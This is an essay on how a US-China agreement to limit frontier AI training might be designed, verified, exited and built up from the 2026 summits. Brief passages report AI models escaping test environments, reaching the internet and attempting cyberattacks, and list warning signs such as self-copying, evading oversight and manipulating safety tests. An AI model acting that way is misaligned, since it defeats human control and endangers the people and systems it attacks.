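In a July workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how such an agreement should end. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed a cap on training, that some weaker states have not, and that no member can switch off another's chips. Under these assumptions, the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation, which may not deter a state that expects its AI to make it dominant.

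Finke looked at earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and its limits should end. Finke recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies that expected the limits to end could spend the final months preparing to race. Conditions based on safety are closer to the agreement's purpose, but companies would have a strong incentive to satisfy the wording of those conditions without making AI safer.

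Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke based this period on a scenario in which an outsider has bought enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest any frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so members would be free to move ahead by the time the outsider was ready.

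A state that left with 100,000 declared chips could perform 10^26 operations in its first month outside. But the other members would have chips of their own and four months' warning, which is long compared with a training run, so a lawful exit would give no one much of a head start. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, which could lengthen the time to breakout to a decade or more. Dismantling them would also make a hidden stock of chips much more valuable, because nobody else could respond quickly. Coe and Vaynman made a similar point about banning nuclear weapons completely.

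An escalator clause like the one in the 1936 naval treaty could let members raise the cap together if an outsider exceeded it. Larger battleships were merely expensive, but if the AI itself is dangerous, matching an outsider's progress adds to the danger, so members would do better to stop the outsider.

### Pressure or shared fear

Washington and Beijing would first have to want an agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, and a simple freeze could preserve it. Suppose this lowers the value of mutual restraint to China in the earlier model from 3 a year to 1.5. China would then comply only if its yearly chance of being caught cheating was at least 78%.

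Salib and Goldstein want the United States to threaten to "throttle" China unless it accepts limits on both countries. The threat would make the agreement more attractive to China by making an open race worse. If throttling cut what an open race is worth to China from 1 to 0.5, the necessary detection rate would fall to 39%.

The United States may not have this much leverage. Three days before the November summit, it tightened controls on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Yet AsiaOne reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC China was ordering few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind. If so, the threat could work for some time, but it will weaken as China learns to make more of its own chips. China must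 also believe that the United States would relax the controls in return for a deal. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts that Washington will end up somewhere in between. That could leave China unsure whether the controls will do it much harm and whether a deal would end them.

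Wagman relies more on shared fear than on pressure, since neither government benefits from losing control of a system that can copy itself, evade oversight or help someone make a biological weapon. Wagman would therefore have the two countries agree on warning signs rather than a general limit on the pace of AI development. Examples include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or increasingly skilled attempts to manipulate safety tests. When the signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. Wagman accepts that verification will never be perfect and asks only that cheating be detectable and carry consequences serious enough to make compliance the better choice.

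This asks less of both countries than the 2025 draft, but most of the warning signs appear inside companies, where a rival cannot see them. Amodei has proposed independent evaluators, who could see them, but Wagman notes that evaluators alone would not reassure a foreign government. The country in the lead would also usually reach a warning sign first and have the most reason to deny it. The company that had to stop would hold the proof, so a rival government might have only suspicions, as three governments did in 1938 when they suspected that Japan was building oversized battleships.

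### What Trump and Xi agreed

So far, the two governments have agreed to nothing close to a cap. Trump announced "joint guardrails" after the Shenzhen summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails" and reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent described a narrower understanding, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He said competition between the two countries would not affect that understanding, and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

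Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump could reject global rules and still, without contradiction, want a deal with China alone. But the American and Chinese accounts overlap only on human control, and neither government has explained how the military understanding will work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

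The understanding would probably survive a good deal of suspicion because it requires so little. Neither leader is likely to want software to start a major military operation without orders. The agreement is shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, so compliance with it would be little evidence of whether either country would keep a cap on training.

Sceptics had expected no more than this. Before the leaders met in Washington in September, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement on AI. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) argued that China was strengthening its position for a long competition rather than seeking breakthroughs. If that is right, China may prefer to wait until it has its own chips and American pressure matters less.

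Supporters of a deal also think goodwill is not enough. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says a deal requires mutual self-interest, not trust. It adds that important groups may not work seriously on slowing AI until at least one of the two governments calls it a priority or a possibility. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which wants a treaty that includes China and has enough enforcement to assure each country that the others will stop.

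### Warning without caps

At the September summit, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Either country can use such a channel without limiting its AI.

Salib and Goldstein describe recent incidents in which unreleased models escaped from their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. If an American model attacked a Chinese power company this way, Beijing might take it for a deliberate act by Washington, much as Britain misread the sinking of the *Athenia*. A quick and believable explanation could prevent a similar error, though a government that had ordered an attack would offer the same explanation.

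A more ambitious version would require each country to tell the other before starting a very large training run, as the 1936 treaty required four months' notice of new warships. Cheating would do much less harm than under a cap, because the honest state would not have stopped its own work. The main risk would be that the honest state prepared less because it had received no warning.

Such a bargain would not slow anyone down by itself, and even so, the country in the lead may not want it. As Daley argued, a country that expects a lasting and decisive lead has no reason to tell its rival how close it is. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
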